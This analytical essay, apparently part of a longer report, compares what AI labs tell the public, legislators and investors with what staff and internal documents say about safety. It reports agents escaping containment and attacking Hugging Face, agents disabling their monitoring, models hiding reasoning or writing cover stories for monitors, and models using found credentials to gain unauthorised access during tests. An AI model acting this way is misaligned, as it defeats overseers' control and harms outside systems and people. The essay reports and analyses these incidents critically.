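On 16 November, two days before that document appeared, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He had announced an investigation in September, and *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) records the subpoena that followed. The suit relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance law, which covers harm to a community's shared rights. No court has yet tested the allegations described below.

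California alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). It says OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Attorney General Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety are deceptive (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

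The most important allegation for comparing internal and public statements is California's claim that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). If both figures use the same definition of an incident, OpenAI had told the public about at most one in three. But the definitions may differ, since investigators could have asked for every minor lapse while OpenAI may have published only those it considered significant. OpenAI may also not have finished reviewing the rest. A court would need both lists to determine why the figures differ.

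OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misaligned behaviour since the incident, and pointed to its technical and independent reports. The first point helps OpenAI more on blame than on foreseeability, because a lab can plan for a problem that every lab has identified. The second point has some support. According to Boone, Bonta noted two of OpenAI's own publications from the autumn, one about agents disabling their monitoring and one about more capable models being harder to supervise.

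"Entirely foreseeable" is probably too strong, at least on the public evidence. OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet and use a message board six weeks before the attack, so another escape was easy to foresee. It was much less obvious that hundreds of agents would organise an attack on another company. OpenAI's word "unprecedented" is fair for the attack but not for the containment failure, since containment had failed at least once before.

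Bonta is seeking penalties of $2,500 per proven violation from each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, plus any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants a court order forcing OpenAI to change its practices.

### Confidence held back, or facts learned later?

Most of the differences between the July and August accounts look like facts OpenAI learned later. Nobody there could have read 70,000 messages by 21 July, so the first account could not have included the number of agents, their motive or Sol's small share. But OpenAI was wrong to write "all evidence suggests" when it had barely begun to examine the evidence.

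The late May warning is different, because somebody at OpenAI knew about it eight weeks before the first account. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident were unaware of the message board and of what the agents' communication meant. That is plausible in a large company, and it would mean that the warning didn't reach those leaders. The people who wrote the first account could then have described a "highly isolated environment" in good faith while colleagues had good reason to doubt it.

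The 5 July incident is harder to explain that way. OpenAI's security team had opened the incident, traced it to agents and repaired the damage, but the company's 21 July account of the break-in didn't mention it. The team may not yet have connected the two events, or OpenAI may have preferred to wait for the full report. The account also left out that OpenAI had approached Hugging Face as a possible victim on 17 July. This is a clearer omission because OpenAI must have known about the contact by 21 July, although leaving it out didn't make anything sound safer.

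GPT-4o is the best example of a company not disclosing how confident its staff were. Staff complained about the schedule before the tests were over, and an OpenAI spokesperson later denied that the company had cut corners. Even in this case, the staff doubted the testing but shared the company's confidence in the model.

In the Hugging Face case, much depends on when the people who wrote the 21 July account learned about the 5 July incident. METR's terms kept it from investigating that, but California can demand the emails.

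## Do executives tell the press, legislators and investors what their staff say?

Employees sometimes compare what executives say in public with what staff say internally, without being subpoenaed. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after about three years of research, most of it at OpenAI. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In seven posts on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives."

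In a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, Coxon wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible," but that he heard the same people "express fear privately."

So Coxon was claiming that people at the labs hold this belief and that their leaders tone it down in public. Colleagues confirmed the first claim within about a day. The second is harder to check, because he didn't name the leaders or quote what they had told him.

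### What Coxon's colleagues confirmed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that a solution was not clearly on track. Superintelligence means AI far smarter than any human, and solving alignment means knowing how to make it reliably pursue its developers' intended goals.

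The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) pointed out that this was a personal estimate, not a company forecast. It was also about future systems. Hubinger stressed that the risk from current models was low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build increasingly capable successors. The State of AI adds that he cited Anthropic's own risk report for the low rating, and that most headlines left this out.

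With that caveat included, Hubinger's 10% doesn't contradict the August report, in which Anthropic rated misalignment risk "low" for the models it had in July. Hubinger was talking about models nobody has built yet. Still, someone who had read only the risk report would be unlikely to guess that the company's head of alignment science puts the chance of extinction above 10%.

Hubinger had already shared this view openly. In an earlier post, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he wrote that most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but that he remained very worried about the future. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes a similar remark from Jan Leike, who left OpenAI over safety in 2024 and joined Anthropic. Leike said researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models weren't really superhuman yet. Hubinger's September post was blunter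 and included a number.

Hubinger's time frame changed when his estimate was retold. His decade runs to 2036, while Coxon's ends around 2030. The blogger paddo (2026) quoted Hubinger correctly in the body of *I Agree With Jacob* but summarised him as putting extinction "at over 10% this decade." If a 10% risk built up evenly over ten years, only about 4 of the 10 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030, so the summary more than doubles the implied risk up to then.

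*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) includes a response from Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on the oversight of AI systems. Marks, who said he was writing in a personal capacity, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior." He thought extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

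Anthropic's official response was much less blunt than what two of its research leads posted on X that week. A spokesperson said that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks." "Unprecedented risks" could mean a 10% chance of extinction or a one-in-a-million chance, which makes it the clearest example of guarded phrasing in the episode. OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets, according to paddo.

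Coxon's evidence warrants caution. Fortune (2026) quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting" and wanted specific instances of negligence that somebody could correct. Coxon told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it would. He gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

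Marks and another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate." This general endorsement gives it some support, but Coxon is still the only named witness in these accounts on whether executives say one thing to reporters and another to colleagues.

### What two dozen anonymous sources can show

In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told Axios that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. They said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, "if not impossible," to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

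Anonymity lets people describe unreleased models without losing their jobs, and having two dozen sources makes it unlikely that one angry person invented the story. But readers can't tell how many of the sources work at each company, or how many had seen the tests themselves rather than heard about them from colleagues. They also can't tell how many people "many employees" means. If a lab had 4,000 staff and only 5% of them held this view, those 200 people would be more than enough to supply a reporter with two dozen sources.

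A letter with named signatories is better evidence of how widespread concern is. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Their request was much milder than an end to training. The letter shows that many people at the labs were worried enough to want a way to slow development, but it doesn't show that they thought the newest models were unfit for release.

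Documents that the companies signed also support some of the anonymous claims. The sources told Axios that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for human monitors. A month earlier, Anthropic had described recognisably the same problem to investors in drier language, saying that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives.

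The hardest claim to assess comes from multiple employees, who told Axios they felt executives had become "out of touch" with how severe the risks are. Marks had written almost the opposite in September, that concern rises with seniority. Perhaps he meant senior researchers, while the anonymous employees meant the people who run the business. Executives' calm public statements are sincere but wrong if the employees are right, and understate what executives believe if Marks is right.

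OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, that "the hardest safety work is still ahead," and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. Both companies addressed their willingness to slow down, but neither said whether most of its staff think it should.

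### What executives had already published

Some executives have stated their fears about AI publicly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 20,000-word essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him writing that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and warning of "real danger." He thought AI might be only one or two years from autonomously building the next generation of AI. In a June essay, Amodei wrote that the risks were "clearly here" and asked for binding rules modelled on the regulation of aircraft. He described aircraft as essential but "capable of killing large numbers of people" if badly designed or operated.

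According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Amodei has also estimated the probability that AI destroys humanity, at between 10% and 25%. That is at least as high as Hubinger's minimum, but the two estimates aren't exactly comparable. When Amodei gave that range on a podcast in 2023, he was estimating the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, including through misuse by people or governments, and that could fall well short of extinction.

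OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was similarly direct in *An Alien Mind*, a post he published on 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned. As quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Hubinger had written something close to this about Anthropic, but Pachocki was describing every lab, including his own. He can't have been responding to Coxon's accusation, which came later.

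Three days before Pachocki's post, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model." Both statements could be true, since the most aligned model may still not be aligned well enough. But customers reading the launch page saw only the reassuring one. On 8 September, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. Pachocki's phrase "for much longer" did not rule that out.

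On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Hubinger posted a line from it: "The speed of development is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe." The next day Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob [Coxon] much more than I disagree with him." According to paddo, their real disagreement was about the remedy. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress."

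Coxon's accusation is therefore not true of everything executives publish. By September 2026, the people running the two labs had written publicly, under their own names, that they thought the technology might soon escape their control. But Coxon was talking about the press, and an executive who is frank in a long essay that few people finish may still be bland in an interview that millions watch. Testing his claim properly would require a record of the private conversations, and no such record is public.

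Official texts on the same subjects do sometimes use softer wording. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, also from June 2026, says that full recursive self-improvement "might increase the risks" of humans losing control. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, about how labs could use a standard measure of a model's raw ability to limit how fast they advance. He justified avoiding unsupervised self-improvement by referring to "our uncertainties about alignment." Hubinger had described the same uncertainties by saying there was no plan yet. Kaplan mentioned alignment only in passing in a technical argument, so he may not have meant to soften anything, but his phrase is much easier to overlook.

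### What legislators heard

A hearing can be a stricter test than an essay, because a senator can ask follow-up questions. But those questions can easily drift from the subject, as they did in the best-known example. In February 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." Senator Richard Blumenthal read that sentence to him at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. Before Altman could respond, Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare, and then asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was.

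Altman talked to the senators about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, later pointed out that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. Altman then said he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world," and that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong."

Altman was more explicit elsewhere. In an interview that January, he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us." Two weeks after the hearing, he signed a one-sentence public statement beginning "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority." Within five months, he spoke of extinction to a technology audience and to the world, but told the Senate about significant harm. He gave no probability in any of these cases, so the difference was in the scope of the harm. Blumenthal is partly to blame, because he offered Altman an easier question. Altman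 also asked at the same hearing for a new agency to license the most powerful models, which suggests he wasn't trying to make the risk look small.

Two years later, Altman testified to the Senate again, at a Commerce Committee hearing largely about competition with China. Asked what would happen if the US required government approval before companies released AI models, he said it would be "disastrous." This reversed much of his 2023 advice, but it doesn't show that his estimate of the danger had fallen. Someone can believe both that AI might kill everyone and that a slow American licensing system would hand the lead to somebody worse. But the senators heard a lot about the drawbacks of regulation, and anyone who judged the danger by his policy advice would have concluded that it had shrunk.

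By 2026 the requests to Washington had become more urgent. Amodei wanted binding rules, and staff and executives had both signed the July letter. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a genuine loss of control was "entirely possible" without action. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, responded to the calls for a slowdown by saying the US couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

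Companies also communicate with legislators through lobbyists. Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, complained of "a long history of tech companies messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A state legislator who meets the lobbyist and never reads Pachocki's post will think OpenAI is much less worried about AI than the post suggests. However, opposing a particular bill is not a statement about how dangerous AI is, and some safety bills are badly drafted.

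The best-known statements are hard to compare directly because they differ in probability, time frame and scope:

| Speaker and audience | How likely | By when | What might happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, on X, 2026 | More than 10% | Within ten years | AI kills all humans |
| Marks, on X, 2026 | "Could" | In the next few years | Extinction or something similarly bad |
| Amodei, on a podcast, 2023 | 10% to 25% | Not given | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation |
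| Amodei, in a public warning, September 2026 | "Could" | Six to twelve months | AI is able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the internet |
| Altman, to the Senate, 2023 | Not given | Not given | "Significant harm to the world" |

The Senate got the vaguest version. The most urgent warning in the table came from a chief executive, Amodei, in September (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It is also the only one people will be able to check fairly soon.

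### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, ahead of its first sale of shares to the public. A prospectus describes a company's business and finances to potential buyers. It must include risk factors, which describe things that could make the shares lose value, usually without estimating how likely they are. Lawyers tend to include a lot of them, because it is harder to sue a company over a danger it warned about.

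Anthropic's IPO filing devotes more space to risks than most, with risk factors filling 93 of its 335 pages by Ortutay's count. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that they run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public. Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models' capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures. It also warned that its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline" as they get better at concealing their objectives.

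Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and accessed somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

Mills called the risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 the wildest in the history of public offerings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and trying to sound as normal as possible, mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Both can be right, because Mills was comparing the filing with other companies' filings and Mowshowitz was comparing it with what he thinks Anthropic believes. Anthropic told investors that concern about existential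 risk exists even "within our organization," which tells them that some people there are worried. Hubinger, who runs alignment science at the company, had presented worry as the normal view there, writing "we really do earnestly believe."

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing covers the risks to shareholders but not many of the risks to everyone else, and called for a second prospectus. The criticism is fair, but it applies to prospectuses in general. Under the ordinary rules, a prospectus includes human extinction as a risk because it would hurt the share price.

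### Fifteen days of amendments

Investors learned more than anyone else about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. The company amended its prospectus twice before selling the shares, and Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the versions' statements on this subject.

| Date | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred" |
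| 2 November | It had "in the past not identified" an acceleration until afterwards, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety framework |
| 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | It didn't consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

Within a week, Anthropic made the first amendment, which replaced a warning that it "may" miss something with an admission that it already had. Such a warning is technically accurate but quite misleading when the company has already missed the thing it warns about, which is one reason securities lawyers dislike this wording.

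The second amendment was a bigger step. Anthropic wrote that it based its determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on the behaviour of its current models. It also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. That sentence may still have been true, because Anthropic's framework has two ways to meet the threshold. One is to build a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 didn't seem close to this. The other is the observed or expected doubling in the pace of progress, which counts only if further acceleration also seems likely.

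The system card and the filing, a day apart, don't contradict each other, but they give opposite impressions. Someone who read only the card would learn that the newest model hadn't met the threshold, while someone who read only the filing would learn that the company had. Anthropic wrote in the card that it planned to publish more soon on the overall trend, but two days after the filing Zinner could find no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

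Anthropic plausibly did change its mind, and the evidence doesn't support the conclusion that it had known since August and waited until the law forced it to speak. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. By 10 November, Anthropic also had more months of data, and METR had just published its estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

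The kind of statement Anthropic was willing to make did change abruptly. In August it had told the public how much acceleration it saw so far, and in November it told investors what it expected. Expectations are worth counting because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has finished, so a company that waits for them will react late. But expectations are also harder to check, and Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Its forecasts for future models are among the things it had redacted from METR's assessment.

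Investors had less reason than other readers to be alarmed by the news. A doubling in the pace of progress is a warning sign under a safety framework, but it is also very good news for a company selling AI. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop," meaning recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic is telling investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. Hubinger's post presents the same development as the main route to extinction. Anthropic can hold both views consistently if it expects to keep the process under control, but a reader could easily see only one of them.

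The determination also committed Anthropic to less than its name might suggest. The framework calls for steps such as recording critical AI development activity and using AI to watch for concerning behaviour by staff and models. It also includes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." None of this required the company to stop, and it went ahead with the sale. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after it raised $81.3 billion, and closed that day 17% above the offer price, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

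OpenAI's prospectus would make a useful comparison, particularly on the break-in at Hugging Face and on Pachocki's view that no lab has solved alignment. PitchBook (2026) reports that OpenAI has also filed one confidentially, and in September its offering had reportedly slipped towards 2027. Outsiders can't read the draft yet, but a company that goes public this way must publish its earlier drafts along with the final filing. If the offering goes ahead, anyone will be able to see which warnings OpenAI added, softened or removed before investors read the prospectus.

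## Is public writing ever less confident about safety than internal writing?

Public writing is sometimes less confident about safety than internal writing. Anthropic's public report made Claude Opus 4.6 look more capable of hidden side tasks than the company privately thought it was. Internal writing is also not always careful, as the emoji polls on staff productivity showed.

Outsiders usually see only a lab's public warning and have to guess the reason for it. The lab may be cautious because a test is unfinished, it may want to impress customers, or its lawyers may have listed everything that could go wrong.

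### "We cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had "critical" cyber capabilities. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model meets this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower.

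According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

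"We cannot rule it out" is a much weaker claim than "we believe it has." Believing that a model is critical means thinking this more likely than not, while being unable to rule it out means only that the chance is too high to ignore. How high that is depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a delay does 1 unit of harm to a lab and prevents 20 units of harm if the model is critical. The delay is worthwhile whenever the chance exceeds 1 in 20, or 5%, so at 6% the lab should treat the model as critical even though it thinks the model probably isn't.

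The phrase therefore sets a minimum probability but no maximum. An OpenAI researcher who put the chance at 6% and one who put it at 90% could both have signed the August statement.

By 1 September, OpenAI had run more tests. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says, "We now believe Astra meets" the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had come across some of those flaws in training. So it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also used two previously unknown flaws.

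OpenAI's own experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, without giving it any ideas. In the system card, OpenAI reports that Astra broke out of the browser after 29 hours, though the experts later found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break out of the official release. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

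The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security lab, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The first condition requires "many" hardened systems, and the expert tests OpenAI described covered two. OpenAI seems to have used its judgement to choose the more alarming label.

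OpenAI changed its wording between August and September because it had new evidence. If its dates are right, it published the August conclusion within a day of reaching it. The internal assessment isn't public, so outsiders can't compare it with the announcement.

### Two models held back

OpenAI had given a similar warning in February 2019 about GPT-2, an early language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. It published a small version but withheld the largest one, fearing that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released bigger versions in stages. By the time it released the full model that November, two graduate students had built their own copy, and OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

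OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. Headlines about an AI "too dangerous to release" left out that uncertainty, and critics still cite GPT-2 as a false alarm.

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, was running Anthropic when it held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reports that the company gave more than 40 organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own code and in open-source software. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) says the announcement came with "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes," including a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system and 181 usable attacks on the Firefox browser.

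Holding the model back was less of a sacrifice than it sounded. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. Anthropic also wrote in a footnote to the model's *System Card* (2026) that its safety framework hadn't required it to withhold the model.

In the same card, Anthropic concluded that "catastrophic risks remain low." It based this on four verdicts about chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research. None of them covered criminals using the model to hack, which was the main reason Anthropic withheld it. This is why the announcement could be alarming and the risk verdict calm without the two conflicting.

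### Does danger sell?

Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are really telling people that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) also treats the warnings as advertisements for the technology's power. The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026) makes the point about Anthropic, noting that awe at its technology helps its business and would help a share sale.

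The argument has some force. People tend to discount a company's claim that its product is the best, but they may more readily believe a claim that it is dangerous, because that sounds like an admission. A company can also make both claims together. OpenAI opened its safety overview of Astra by calling it "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed," and in the next sentence said it was the first to reach the critical level.

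Some security specialists thought Anthropic had exaggerated. The Star's *Is Anthropic's new AI really that scary?* (2026) quotes Gary McGraw, a veteran security researcher, as saying the technology "is not too dangerous to release." It also reports that independent researchers soon got existing AI systems to find the same security holes. That would seriously weaken Anthropic's case if the older systems searched as much code with no hints, but a hole is far easier to find once somebody has announced roughly where it is.

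Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported in May, a month after the release, that the early fears were "looking overstated." The lack of a wave of attacks in that month is weak evidence that the danger was exaggerated, because Anthropic had kept the model away from the people most likely to misuse it, and that precaution may have prevented attacks.

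### The replies

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls the marketing theory clearly false. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He also points out that the labs' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. This is good evidence that the fear is real, but it doesn't rule out that marketing influenced which anecdotes went into an announcement, since a company can believe its own warning and also notice that the warning is good marketing.

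Spending and delays are harder to fake than statements. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. But OpenAI didn't put a price on the delays, and it had other reasons to slow down after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause.

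Anthropic's behaviour that summer fits poorly with the marketing theory. A few days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Two weeks later, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, Anthropic was promising customers 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, while OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. If alarm reliably sold AI, Anthropic would have had little reason to sound calmer as its share sale approached.

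Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Jacob Coxon, who gave up unvested Anthropic shares when he resigned, said his fears were not a "marketing stunt." Giving up the shares is good evidence that he meant it, but little evidence of Anthropic's motives.

Outside tests support the claim that Mythos Preview was unusually capable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so the testers couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

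In May the institute tested a newer version of Claude Mythos. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* adds that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded the institute's forecast. Anthropic was right about the trend, but its model was less of an exception than the April announcement suggested.

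### What would settle it?

The best evidence of whether a public warning is sincere would be internal messages from the weeks before the announcement. Anthropic's warnings to governments about Mythos Preview were sincere if its engineers sounded just as frightened in private, but would have been marketing if they had told each other that the model was a modest improvement.

Without those messages, we can look for precautions that a lab took before it had an audience. In February, Anthropic delayed widespread internal use of an early version of Mythos Preview for a 24-hour alignment review, the first time it had done this. The delay was short, and the public knows about it only from Anthropic, but it came six weeks before the announcement.

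The kind of danger a company admits to also matters. Saying that its model can break into anything advertises the model, whereas saying that it left its bioweapon filters off for eleven months only makes the company look careless. A lab using alarm as marketing would publish many admissions of the first kind and as few as possible of the second. Anthropic has published both, which counts in its favour.

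In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the idea that today's kind of AI agent could become superintelligent by itself. He suspects the labs' alarm comes from an ideology of technological salvation rather than from marketing, and thinks they could drop their riskiest agents with almost no loss of projected revenue. If he is right, the alarm is sincere, so internal messages would express as much of it as public ones, and both would be badly calibrated.

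### Warnings about everything

Legal caution can make a public document sound less confident about safety than an internal one without making it more informative. A safety team might write to its managers about the two risks that worry it most. After legal review, the public version may include those two in a long list of things that "could" happen, like the risk factors in a prospectus, without singling them out.

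Suppose ten of the hundred risks have a 20% chance of happening and the other ninety have a 0.1% chance. The average is about 2%. Even a reader who knew that average and applied it to every risk would overestimate the ninety unlikely ones about twentyfold and underestimate the ten likelier ones about tenfold.

Vague risk ratings are much better than none, because readers can at least see which worries are bigger and which are growing. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons lower than the risk from novel ones, and said it held its conclusion about automated research "with less confidence than for any prior model." Anthropic also wrote that it was not confident it had identified all the problems of the kind it had found in its own safety process. A warning is informative only if the company would have left it out had things been better,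 and almost any company could truthfully write this one in any year.

### Four directions

A public document can express more confidence than its internal counterpart about one danger and less about another, so readers have to compare the two claim by claim. Outsiders sometimes can't do this. OpenAI's published account of Astra's safeguards summarizes a longer internal report, and outsiders can't tell whether the missing details would worry or reassure them.

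| The public text is | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Surer of safety | Anthropic told the public that its research speed-up was "not yet" a factor of 2, and wrote privately that more than 2 was plausible | The internal text contains a doubt or a bad result that the public one lacks |
| Surer of danger | Anthropic published Opus 4.6's skill at hidden side tasks, and told METR privately that the real skill was probably lower | The internal text contains a reassuring fact, or a doubt about the alarming result, that the public one lacks |
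| Vaguer | OpenAI summarised its internal report on Astra's safeguards and left out details that might help attackers | The verdict is the same, but the public gets fewer numbers, conditions or reasons to check it with |
| Unchanged | METR read both versions of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report and found the redactions small and reasonable | The verdict, its scope and the main doubts are the same in both texts |

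## Why does stated confidence change with the audience?

When a doubt in an internal text is missing from the public one, somebody may have wanted to hide it, but there are also several more ordinary explanations. Readers can often tell them apart because each leaves a different pattern in the documents.

### Causes that need no motive

Someone summarizing a long document in a page will keep the verdicts and drop the qualifications, because a qualification makes no sense without its verdict. Anthropic's August risk report was 186 pages long by Mowshowitz's count. Most reporters led with the misalignment rating, while The Next Web argued that the fourth section, on chemical and biological weapons, contained the most serious matter.

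If summarising causes the change in confidence, a lab's internal summaries should omit the same hedges as its public ones, and both should omit doubts about alarming claims as often as doubts about reassuring ones. But a risk report consists mostly of reasons for thinking the models are safe, so most of its hedges weaken reassuring claims, and an editor who cuts both kinds of hedge at the same rate will still make the report more reassuring.

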